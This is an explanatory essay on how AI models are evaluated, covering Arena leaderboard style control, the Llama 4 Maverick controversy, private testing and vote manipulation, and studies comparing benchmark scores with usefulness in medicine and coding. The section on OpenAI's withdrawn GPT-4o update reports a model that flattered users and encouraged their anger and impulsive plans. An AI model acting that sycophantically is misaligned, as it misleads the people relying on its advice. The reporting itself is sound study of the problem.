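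By August 2024, some users thought the ranking did not match their experience. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked above several much larger ones, and Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many people expected. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, tested whether the style of the answers was responsible in *Does style matter?* (2024).

LMSYS added style to the Bradley–Terry formula. If a and b are the strengths of the two models, the version for length is

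$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b + \gamma z)}} \qquad z \propto \frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

Dividing by the combined length makes 20 extra tokens count for a lot between two short answers and very little between two long ones. The computer estimates γ and the models' strengths together from the votes. If longer answers win more often than their models' strengths can explain, γ rises and the wordy models lose some points.

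LMSYS did the same for headings, lists and bold text. Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold. Assuming LMSYS measured differences in length in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of the time if the two models were equally good.

The table shows how some places changed. The site lets models share a place when their scores are too close to separate.

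| Model | Ordinary ranking | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Three models that had tied for sixth place ended up 14 places apart. The leader stayed first, so style alone did not explain its rank.

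This does not prove that long answers had fooled the voters. LMSYS points out that a model that works through a problem step by step will write more and also make fewer mistakes. Style control would then remove points the model had earned. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to show people the same answer in randomly chosen styles, which LMSYS hoped to do.

Tone also matters, though apparently much less. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) used a Gemini model to classify the tone of the answers. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some visitors type requests such as "Roast me". These figures partly reflect which models tend to write cheerful answers. After Chen and colleagues adjusted for the models' strengths and for formatting, the coefficient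 for a very positive tone was only 0.029, compared with 0.238 for length, and the number of emoji made almost no difference.

Style control later became the standard method for ordinary chat, judging by an August 2025 entry in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. In that entry, Arena made an exception for the search leaderboard because style seemed to affect votes differently there. In May 2026 Arena used the same technique to adjust for two other biases in votes from a new format that turns some private chats into battles. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat.

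### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download in early April 2025. The launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduces in *llama 4*, advertised an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, testers then noticed that the site labelled this version as optimised for conversation and that it was not the one Meta had released.

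LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles and added the released version to the site. It wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The released version ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

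The fall of about 30 places exaggerates the difference in quality, because neighbouring models often had nearly the same score. The released model also did respectably on Epoch AI's overall capability score, ranking 15th of the 101 models listed on the *Llama 4 Maverick* page when it came out.

The case shows that a company can raise a model many places in the ranking by tuning it for voters. Part of the gain came from style and tone, since the experimental version dropped when Chen and colleagues adjusted for them. Voters did prefer that version, so the case doesn't show that it was a worse assistant. The clearest harm was to people who downloaded Maverick because of its score of 1417 and got a different model. Meta had an incentive to advertise that score, since the benefit of being ranked depends mainly on a model's place.

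### Private tests and unequal data

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 versions of its models on the site under false names before releasing Llama 4, that Google had tested 10 between January and March, and that no university had tested any. The researchers combined records of about 2 million battles between 243 models. Many of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they began the study because they thought the site was showing visitors one of Cohere's models too rarely.

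A company that tests many versions of a model can publish only the best score. Part of the winner's lead is then luck, because the scores are noisy. To measure this on the real site, Singh and colleagues secretly entered two identical copies of a model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four models ranked between them. They also entered two different release candidates of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

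These gaps are small. A model with a 17-point lead is expected to win 52.4% of the time, and one with a 38-point lead 55.4%. In both experiments, the margins of error overlapped. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but they report its result inconsistently: one passage gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points from 20 versions. The real experiments are better evidence, although a test of two copies of one model shows little about how much 27 different versions could gain.

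The study also found large differences in how much data companies received. A company that runs its model on its own servers can record the questions visitors ask it. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights received 29.7% combined. A single OpenAI or Google model took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with a maximum of 3.3% for the startup Reka.

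Old questions are useful to developers because some are asked again. Of the questions Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January. To estimate how much a developer could gain, Singh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on three mixtures of data, with the same amount of training for each. They tested the resulting models on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult questions from Arena visitors. GPT-4o judged the models' answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many academic subjects.

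| Arena data in the training mixture | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to the Arena and do not carry over to broader ability. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. Practice answering people's questions is unlikely to teach a model more chemistry or law, so a flat MMLU score is no surprise. A better comparison would have used requests from people who had never visited the Arena, such as a company's customers.

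Arena's visitors are an unusual group. Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mainly enthusiasts and researchers. Singh and colleagues cite an analysis of 33,000 published conversations that found dozens of questions mentioning *Star Trek* and none mentioning Chaucer.

Another complaint concerned models that the site had stopped showing to visitors. Singh and colleagues counted 205 of them, while the official list had 47. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the conditions of the contest stay the same, but the share of questions in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. If a model was good at Russian but was removed early, its score would hardly reflect this and would also distort the scores of the models it had been compared with.

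### LMArena's reply and the new rules

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. In March 2024, LMArena had published its policy on testing unreleased models, and any developer could have models tested under it. Cohere itself had tested nine such models since January 2025, including those that handle images. LMArena (2025) had also advertised that it had run more than 300 pre-release evaluations.

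The two sides disagreed less about the share of data than they seemed to. LMArena objected that open models had 40.9% of the battles, not 8.8%. The 8.8% figure counts only models whose developers publish training code or data as well as weights. Singh and colleagues' own estimates add up to 38.6% once the other models with downloadable weights are included.

LMArena's best argument is that it keeps collecting votes after a model's release, so the effect of a lucky start should fade. By its calculation, choosing the best of 50 versions adds only about 11 points to the winner's score once that version has 3,000 votes. A model with an 11-point lead would be expected to win 51.6% of its battles against the lower-rated model. Any larger gain must come from a version that voters prefer, and LMArena thinks that helping companies find such versions is good.

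Willison was disappointed by LMArena's first public response because companies could still try dozens of versions and quietly withdraw those that scored poorly. This gives companies a reason to build models for the site, and it hides how their other attempts did. New votes can correct a score that was too high by chance, but a version that wins by writing longer answers will keep winning. Vote counts can't show whether the search for such versions helps people, because that depends on how well votes reflect what people need.

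LMArena correctly replied to the ArenaHard experiment that a fixed test with a language model as judge is not the Arena. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings correlated 98.6% with the Arena's, but that figure was for models in general. The 2025 translation results showed how badly such agreement can break down when developers train a model towards the test.

The site has since changed several of its rules:

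- In July 2025 it began to give more weight to rarely seen pairings, which widened the margins of error and produced more ties.
- In September 2025 it began to mark a score as "preliminary" if the model had been tested anonymously before its release, until enough new votes came in.
- By April 2026, a company that wanted a score at launch for a model not yet generally available had to confirm in writing that the version on the site was identical to the one it would release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) states that Arena will otherwise remove the model until it can test it again.
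- Arena now keeps a public list of the models it has retired.

The written confirmation addresses what happened with Maverick. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and to cap the number of versions a company could test at once, for example at three. These two changes would have done the most to limit private testing, but Arena did not adopt them. The newer policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows companies to test several versions and receive the results privately, along with conversations that help them improve their models.

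In June 2026 Arena also launched a leaderboard for agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a command line. It uses signs of how the work went, such as whether people download the files. These measures have had faults too. One, meant to show how well a model responds to correction, counted only the times a user pointed out a mistake and the model then fixed it. A model that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to score, and one that got everything right earned nothing. Arena changed the rule in September.

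### How few votes can change the leader?

In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) studied 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models. For each vote, they estimated how much the scores would move if it were missing or had gone the other way. They then altered votes, starting with the most influential, and recalculated the ranking. Reversing three votes, deleting five or adding nine was enough to change which model ranked first.

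Altering votes at random hardly affected the overall order. The result depends on finding the few votes that matter and on having two models almost level at the top. Close contests occur in sport too, and Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that deleting 24 of 109,892 basketball results changed the leading team. They also applied a stricter test, in which the lower model had to overtake by more than the margin of error. This took about 13 times as many changes on average across their datasets. A leaderboard that shows near-equal models as tied is therefore much harder to overturn than one that always names a single winner.

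The numbers for reversing and deleting votes overstate how easily an outsider could cheat, because visitors cannot reverse or delete other people's votes. They would have to add votes, after working out which model wrote which answer. The simplest way to identify a model is to ask its name, but Arena discards conversations that contain such questions. These conversations account for less than 4% of all votes. Since September 2025, Arena has also discarded votes from people whose voting patterns look statistically abnormal.

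However, the nine added votes did not have to be dishonest. The leader changed even when Oyarhoseini and colleagues could choose only which models were paired, and the model with the higher score won every time. So in a close race, the site's choice of pairings can affect which model comes first. This gives buyers good reason to ignore the order of the top few models, though it does not cast much doubt on a lead of 100 points.

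### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI had a similar problem with user approval in April 2025, though no leaderboard was involved. On 24 April it began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later, and on 2 May published an account of what had gone wrong, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

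OpenAI had trained the model by reinforcement learning with several sources of reward. The update added another, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI thought that its combined changes had weakened the main source of reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests. An A/B test, which gave a small share of users the new version and left the rest on the old one, suggested that people liked the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and a few were concerned about changes in its tone. None of the tests used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had to weigh good test results against the testers' impressions. It relied on the test results and released the model,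 which it later called the wrong decision.

All of the feedback came from people using ChatGPT, and no public ranking was involved, so the episode can't show that competition on Arena makes models flatter people. It doesn't show that the thumbs-up data was the only cause either, because the update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier chats and brought in newer data. OpenAI thought that each change had looked helpful by itself but that together they might have caused the flattery.

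The OpenAI case shows that a model can please users in a trial and still be bad enough to be withdrawn within days. A thumbs-up has the same weakness as an Arena vote, because people give both soon after reading an answer, often before they can find out whether the advice was good. The testers had noticed something in the model's behaviour that the scores did not reflect. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns like the testers' block a release even when the A/B results look good.

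## Do high benchmark scores predict usefulness in practice?

Language researchers knew long before chat models that a system could do well on tests and disappoint in use. Jack Godfrey, one of the creators of a widely used collection of recorded telephone calls, saw a large gap between how systems did in academic contests and on the tasks that government and industry sponsors cared about. Church and Hestness named this gap "Godfrey's Gap".

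Church and Hestness mainly blame the gap between benchmark scores and practical usefulness on the assumption that training data and test data come from the same source. They compare this assumption to a student asking what will be on the exam. Developers have to train on existing text and recordings that they are allowed to use. Their users later bring new topics and slang, and often private material that no developer has seen. Funders have tried to narrow the gap by paying for work on adapting systems to new subjects and to languages with little or no data.

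A benchmark score can understate how well a system works. Church and Hestness describe a system that names objects in photographs and is marked right on about half of them. The answer key has only one label per object, so if that label is "baseball cap", the answers "cap" and "green hat" both count as errors.

Godfrey's Gap is the observation that systems with high benchmark scores are not always useful in practice. Optimising the score may cause this gap, but a system can also fail its users because the test never resembled their work. The main studies in medicine and software cannot show whether optimisation was the cause, because they made no before-and-after comparison. The 2025 translation results roughly allowed such a comparison for Command A.

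In *I dont like leaderboards*, Ehud Reiter gives several reasons to expect a gap between benchmark scores and practical usefulness. Some of the data is artificial. The forecasts in WeatherGov, a dataset that many papers used to test text generation, came from a program with hand-written rules, so researchers were training neural networks to imitate a program that anyone who needed forecasts would have run directly. Most leaderboards also report average performance, while many users need a guaranteed minimum, especially where mistakes are dangerous. In Reiter's field, leaderboards also seldom measure factual accuracy properly, probably because checking it is a lot of work.

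Reiter also complains that researchers neglect problems that no leaderboard covers, such as finding out what users want and keeping a system working as the world changes. Here he does suspect that the competition for scores is to blame, but he has no data to support this.

### Medical advice from chat models

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether chat models help people decide what to do about symptoms. They recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a 20-year-old student with a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants imagined themselves in a scenario, chose one of five actions ranging from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Four other doctors drew up the lists of relevant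 conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned people to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most meant a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
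| Model mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant listed one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group, which used what people already had at home, did about as well at choosing an action as the people with a chat model. Its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

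Some of the loss came from participants leaving out important information, which happened in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

Performance fell further when participants chose among the suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so their selection was hardly better than chance. The drop between the second and third rows of the table partly reflects these shorter lists, since naming fewer conditions leaves fewer chances to include a relevant one.

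Bean and colleagues then checked whether a benchmark would have predicted this, using 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, which is based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right. Across scenarios and models, exam scores and people's results were largely uncorrelated. This is good evidence that a model's score on exam questions about a condition doesn't predict how well people with that condition will fare when they use it. Because the study included only three models, all of about the same generation, it is weak evidence about whether a much better model would help people more.

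Simulated users did not predict the results with real people well either. The researchers had a language model play the participant in 300 conversations. It named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time, both well above the human results. The simulated users also varied much less than real people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose the right action or none did. Where simulated users did 10 points better at choosing an action, real people did only about 2 to 3 points better. For naming conditions, simulated and human results were unrelated.

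The participants were not ill, and someone in real pain might describe it in more detail or in less. The models are also more than two years old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether the people using them will also do better. The trial shows that high scores did not predict usefulness for these models and these users. It does not show whether training for medical exams was the cause.

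*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls part of the problem the "preformulation gap". Patients often describe their symptoms vaguely, understate them or focus on the wrong thing, and somebody has to turn these accounts into a question that a clinician could answer. The examiner has already done this for an exam question.

People with medical training seem to get more out of the models. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 students, in which those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without. On one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero. According to a review of trials in *AI Consilium* (2026), AI help also improved practising doctors' diagnoses in a 2026 trial, but doctors with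 AI did not reliably beat the AI working alone, so they may not make full use of the model's abilities. In another experiment in the review, systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy, even when they were shown visual explanations of the advice.

A badly designed test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. A study in *Nature Medicine* reported that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, object that the test made the model answer with one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. They gave five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, 17 scenarios both in that format and as messages like those a patient might write. The models did worse in the four-letter format. But the researchers supplied the messages,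 so the experiment leaves out the difficulty Bean's participants had describing their symptoms.

### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

Software is a useful comparison because benchmark tasks can come directly from real work. SWE-bench Verified uses bugs that people reported in open-source projects. A program scores each fix, or patch, by running tests that came with the original human fix. But a maintainer has to accept a patch before it becomes part of the project, and maintainers also care about things the tests don't check.

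In August 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, compared how often AI-written code passes tests with how often a project maintainer could accept it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large software projects and passed the human-written tests in 38% of its attempts (±19 percentage points). METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports that its staff then examined 15 of the patches and found none that a maintainer could have accepted without changes.

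| Problem | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Faulty formatting or similar | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests was a good sign that the main function worked, but the other problems were about as common in patches that passed as in patches that failed. The figures are rough because the last column covers only four patches, so each one accounts for 25 percentage points.

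A patch that nobody would accept can still save time. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a patch that had passed the tests. The original developers took 1.3 hours on average to do the tasks from scratch.

The reviewers in that study were METR's own staff. For a larger study published in March, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and the second half of 2025 (GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5). The maintainers did not know who or what had written each patch, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests.

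Maintainers also disagree with one another, so METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before. The reviewers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore adjusted each model's result:

$$\text{adjusted acceptance} = \frac{\text{share of the model's patches accepted}}{0.68}$$

A model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below the automatic score on average, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of these patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else or did not fix the reported fault.

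METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work. Each model had one attempt, while a human developer would normally get comments and revise. METR also thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems.

Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI warns that the tests in such benchmarks are sometimes too strict, because their writers checked for one particular change and did not allow for other ways of making it. METR looked for this by having maintainers review failed patches for 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue.

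Both METR studies found a gap between scores and usefulness. Neither tested whether optimising the score caused it, although the 2025 study suggests how it could. Developers increasingly use automatic tests as the reward in reinforcement learning, so models may improve faster at what tests can check than at documentation or readable style. If so, the gap should widen with each generation of models. In the 2026 data, the automatic score rose about 10 points a year faster than acceptance, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR counted only models that were state of the art at release, the difference shrank to about 4 points with a standard error of 12, which is no evidence that the gap is widening.

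In a proper experiment, researchers would train a copy of a model further on automatic tests, then have maintainers review patches from both the original and the copy without knowing which model wrote each patch.

### Does AI make developers faster?

A maintainer's approval is still only a partial measure of practical utility, since a developer may spend longer correcting a model than it would have taken to write the code. Becker, Rush and colleagues measured this directly in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in a code editor called Cursor.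 The measure was

$$\text{change} = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1$$

with an adjustment for how difficult the developers had expected each task to be. The result was +19%, so a task that would have taken an hour took about 71 minutes. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%.

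At the time, the best models could resolve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified without help. But the benchmark doesn't compare a model with someone who already knows the code. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. AI slowed them more on the kinds of task they knew best. Earlier experiments had found that AI made people 21% to 56% faster on tasks researchers set, such as writing a basic web server. Becker and colleagues write that their result is consistent with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

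METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and newer tools, and published the results in February (METR, 2026). In the results, a negative figure means AI saved time.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

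METR considers the newer figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, although METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do by hand. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. AI saves the most time on tasks like these, so METR believes the true gain was probably larger than it estimated.

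Other ways of measuring the gain also have problems. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work in March 2026 and multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025. March 2025 fell within the first trial, when developers who believed AI was speeding them up were actually slower. The survey asked different people about value instead of speed, so the two results don't strictly conflict, but they are a reason to distrust the size of such estimates. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated how long engineers would have needed to produce the same code without OpenAI's Codex. It treats the result as an upper limit on the time saved, because without the tool the engineers would have built less or built something else.

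The trials measure usefulness, and the first one shows that the tools could hinder experts while benchmark scores were rising quickly. We can't determine from the trials whether tuning to benchmarks made the tools less useful. The change in results between early and late 2025 may not be reliable, but it suggests that the tools became more useful as their scores rose.

### Large differences, small differences and particular uses

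Benchmarks would be of little use if every one of them ranked models differently, but they mostly agree, as the rankings on image datasets and on SuperGLUE's separate tasks showed. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability score, which makes sense only if some common factor raises or lowers a model's results on most of them. In its simplest form, the idea is

$$\text{score}_{m,b} = a_b + k_b \times \text{ability}_m + s_{m,b}$$

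Here $a_b$ sets the general level of scores on benchmark b, $k_b$ is how strongly those scores depend on general ability, and $s_{m,b}$ is the part of the score specific to model m on that benchmark. A company's own work, such as answering letters about insurance claims, can count as one more benchmark.

If the general factor gives one model a big lead, peculiarities will seldom reverse it. Suppose each model's peculiar part on the insurance letters has a standard deviation of about 5 points. A model with a 20-point lead in general ability will then be better for the company more than 99% of the time. With a 3-point lead, it will be better only about 66% of the time.

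METR's review of patches fits this pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 30 of the 95 issues and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 51, and maintainers also accepted many more of the newer model's patches. Claude Opus 4 passed on 60, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches than of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on 63, only three more than Opus 4, but wrote clearly better code. GPT-5 passed on 61 and wrote considerably worse code than either. In the medical trial, Command R+ named relevant conditions least often of the models when working alone and most often in conversation with people, though the differences in conversation were small enough to be due to chance.

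A small or uncertain difference in scores can also hide a large difference in usefulness. METR publishes a "time horizon" for each model, which is how long a person would take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A forum post, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, points out that the margins of error for GPT-4 (March 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) overlap substantially, although it describes the newer model as obviously more capable.

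Agreement among benchmarks is weaker evidence of usefulness than it looks. Most benchmarks supply a complete question and leave out the user, so their scores could agree closely even if they all miss the same aspect of usefulness. Correlations also tend to be high when a comparison includes both old and new models, because the newer models are better at nearly everything. Such correlations are little help in comparing two models released in the same month.

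Tests built from professional work avoid some of these faults. For GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, experienced people in 44 occupations supplied tasks based on their own work. Professionals then compared the models' results with those of human experts without knowing which was which. This addresses Reiter's complaints about artificial data and crude metrics. But the model still gets a full brief and produces only one version, so the test leaves out cases where a client forgets to mention something important. METR suspects that its findings about code also apply to GDPval-AA, a variant of the test.

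Even a correct ranking of models for a particular use does not show whether the best one is worth using. That depends on what the user would do without it and what they already know. The people in the Oxford trial had search engines, which served them at least as well as any of the three models. The developers in METR's first trial had years of experience with their own code, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet slowed many of them down. It might still have saved hours for someone new to the same project.

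## Which evaluations keep the lost information, and are they used?

Whether a system is useful depends on who uses it and why, but most benchmarks test the system alone. Karen Sparck Jones argued in *Automatic language and information processing* (2001) that evaluators should test the whole "setup", meaning the system together with its data, its users and their purpose.

She reviewed six tasks, most of which DARPA had evaluated, and found that the scores left out something important in each. In document retrieval, a search might return two relevant documents with nearly the same paragraph on laser printing. A reader learns almost nothing from the second after reading the first, but precision and recall count both in full. In a spoken travel enquiry, a system that mishears part of a request can ask a question and still get the details in the same number of turns, so its higher word error rate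 doesn't leave the traveller worse off. The MUC organisers never stated what the extracted facts were for, yet an analyst reading an alert can tolerate a slightly wrong company name, while the same mistake in a database could corrupt other records.

Sparck Jones wanted to keep laboratory tests. She thought they had produced solid technology for speech recognition and retrieval, and suited tasks with a clear core, such as transcription. Summarisation has no such core, because the right summary depends on who will read it. She also conceded that testing with real users is difficult and expensive, as the ATIS organisers had found in their logfile trial, and that some components, such as parsers, have no users to test them with.

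### Tests of specific behaviour

A cheaper way to recover some of the lost information is to test one behaviour at a time. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a method borrowed from software engineering. The tester lists the abilities a task needs, such as handling negation or names, and writes up to three kinds of test for each:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers.
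- An invariance test changes something that should not matter, such as the city in a tweet about an airline, and checks that the system's answer stays the same.
- A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect. If the tester adds "You are lame." to a tweet, the system should not judge the tweet more positive.

A minimum functionality test for negation starts from the template "I [negation] [positive verb] the [thing]." The tester fills each gap from a list, such as "didn't" and "can't say I" for the negation, "love" and "like" for the verb, and "food", "flight" and "service" for the thing. These lists give 12 sentences, from "I didn't love the food" to "I can't say I like the service". All of them are negative, so the failure rate is the share that the system doesn't label negative. With longer lists, Google's commercial system failed on 76.4% of the sentences.

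The table shows failure rates on other tests for three commercial systems and for RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT trained on film reviews.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 2.6% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 7.2% |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4% | 100% | 100% | 30.2% |
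| Changing a place name changes the answer | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 6.4% |
| Adding an insult makes the answer more positive | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 13.2% |

An ordinary test set can miss such faults even when it contains the right kind of sentence. BERT was right on 91.5% of the film-review sentences with a negation, but failed 84.8% of the tests like the one about the plane. Other words in a review probably reveal the opinion, and the templates leave them out.

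A customer can't tell from a 100% failure rate on one template how often such sentences will appear in their own data. Passing a test is also weak evidence. When the commercial systems passed simple fairness checks, Ribeiro and colleagues concluded only that the systems were not unfair enough to fail them.

CheckList takes little time to use. Microsoft's team spent about five hours with the researchers, implemented about 20 tests and found many previously unknown bugs in a product it had already tested extensively, including for negation. The team said it would add CheckList to its development process. In a separate experiment, 18 people spent two hours testing a BERT model trained to recognise duplicate Quora questions, a task on which BERT had outscored people in GLUE. Those without help found an average of 2.2 bugs worth fixing. Those with a list of abilities to check found 5.5, and those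 who also had templates found 6.2, so most of the benefit came from the list.

### Many metrics for every task

Researchers at Stanford tried to measure much more at once. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, introduced HELM, which tested 30 models on 16 core scenarios, such as answering questions about books or summarising news. For each scenario they wanted seven kinds of metric:

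- accuracy
- calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right
- robustness to changes such as typing errors
- fairness, for example when the dialect changes
- bias
- toxicity
- efficiency

HELM measured 98 of the 112 possible combinations of its 16 core scenarios and 7 metrics. Before HELM, the average model had results on only 17.9% of the core scenarios, so buyers often could not compare two models at all. HELM raised this to 96.0%. The evaluation cost $38,001 for commercial models and took about 19,500 GPU hours for the rest.

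Accuracy, robustness and fairness mostly rose and fell together, but there were exceptions. TNLG v2, a large model from Microsoft and Nvidia, was the third most accurate at answering questions about stories, with 72.6%. When the researchers added changes such as typing errors to the text, its accuracy fell to 38.9%, a drop that would matter to a company whose customers often mistype.

HELM's organisers still needed a way to rank the models. They used the mean win rate, which *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) identifies as a form of Borda count. With S scenarios and M models, model m gets

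$$\text{mean win rate}_m = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{\text{number of models that } m \text{ beats on scenario } s}{M-1}$$

*InstructEval* (2023) explains that HELM calculated win rates for one metric at a time, which kept fairness results separate from accuracy results. But a win rate doesn't show how large each win was, and it depends on which other models are compared. Suppose A beats B on one scenario and B beats A on another, so both have a win rate of 50%. If model C is added and finishes between them on the first scenario and last on the second, A's win rate rises to 75% while B's stays at 50%, although neither model has changed.

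A year later, Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) released *HELM Lite*, a simpler version that covered only capabilities. They dropped the robustness and fairness tests because the results had correlated well with accuracy, and calibration because many companies no longer revealed their models' probabilities. Dropping tests that correlate with accuracy is sensible for ranking models in general, but it would hide a case like TNLG v2. GPT-4 had the highest win rate, although other models were best at answering questions about stories and at answering questions from Wikipedia. GPT-4 Turbo did worse partly because it followed instructions less well, and the scoring could penalise a correct answer in the wrong format.

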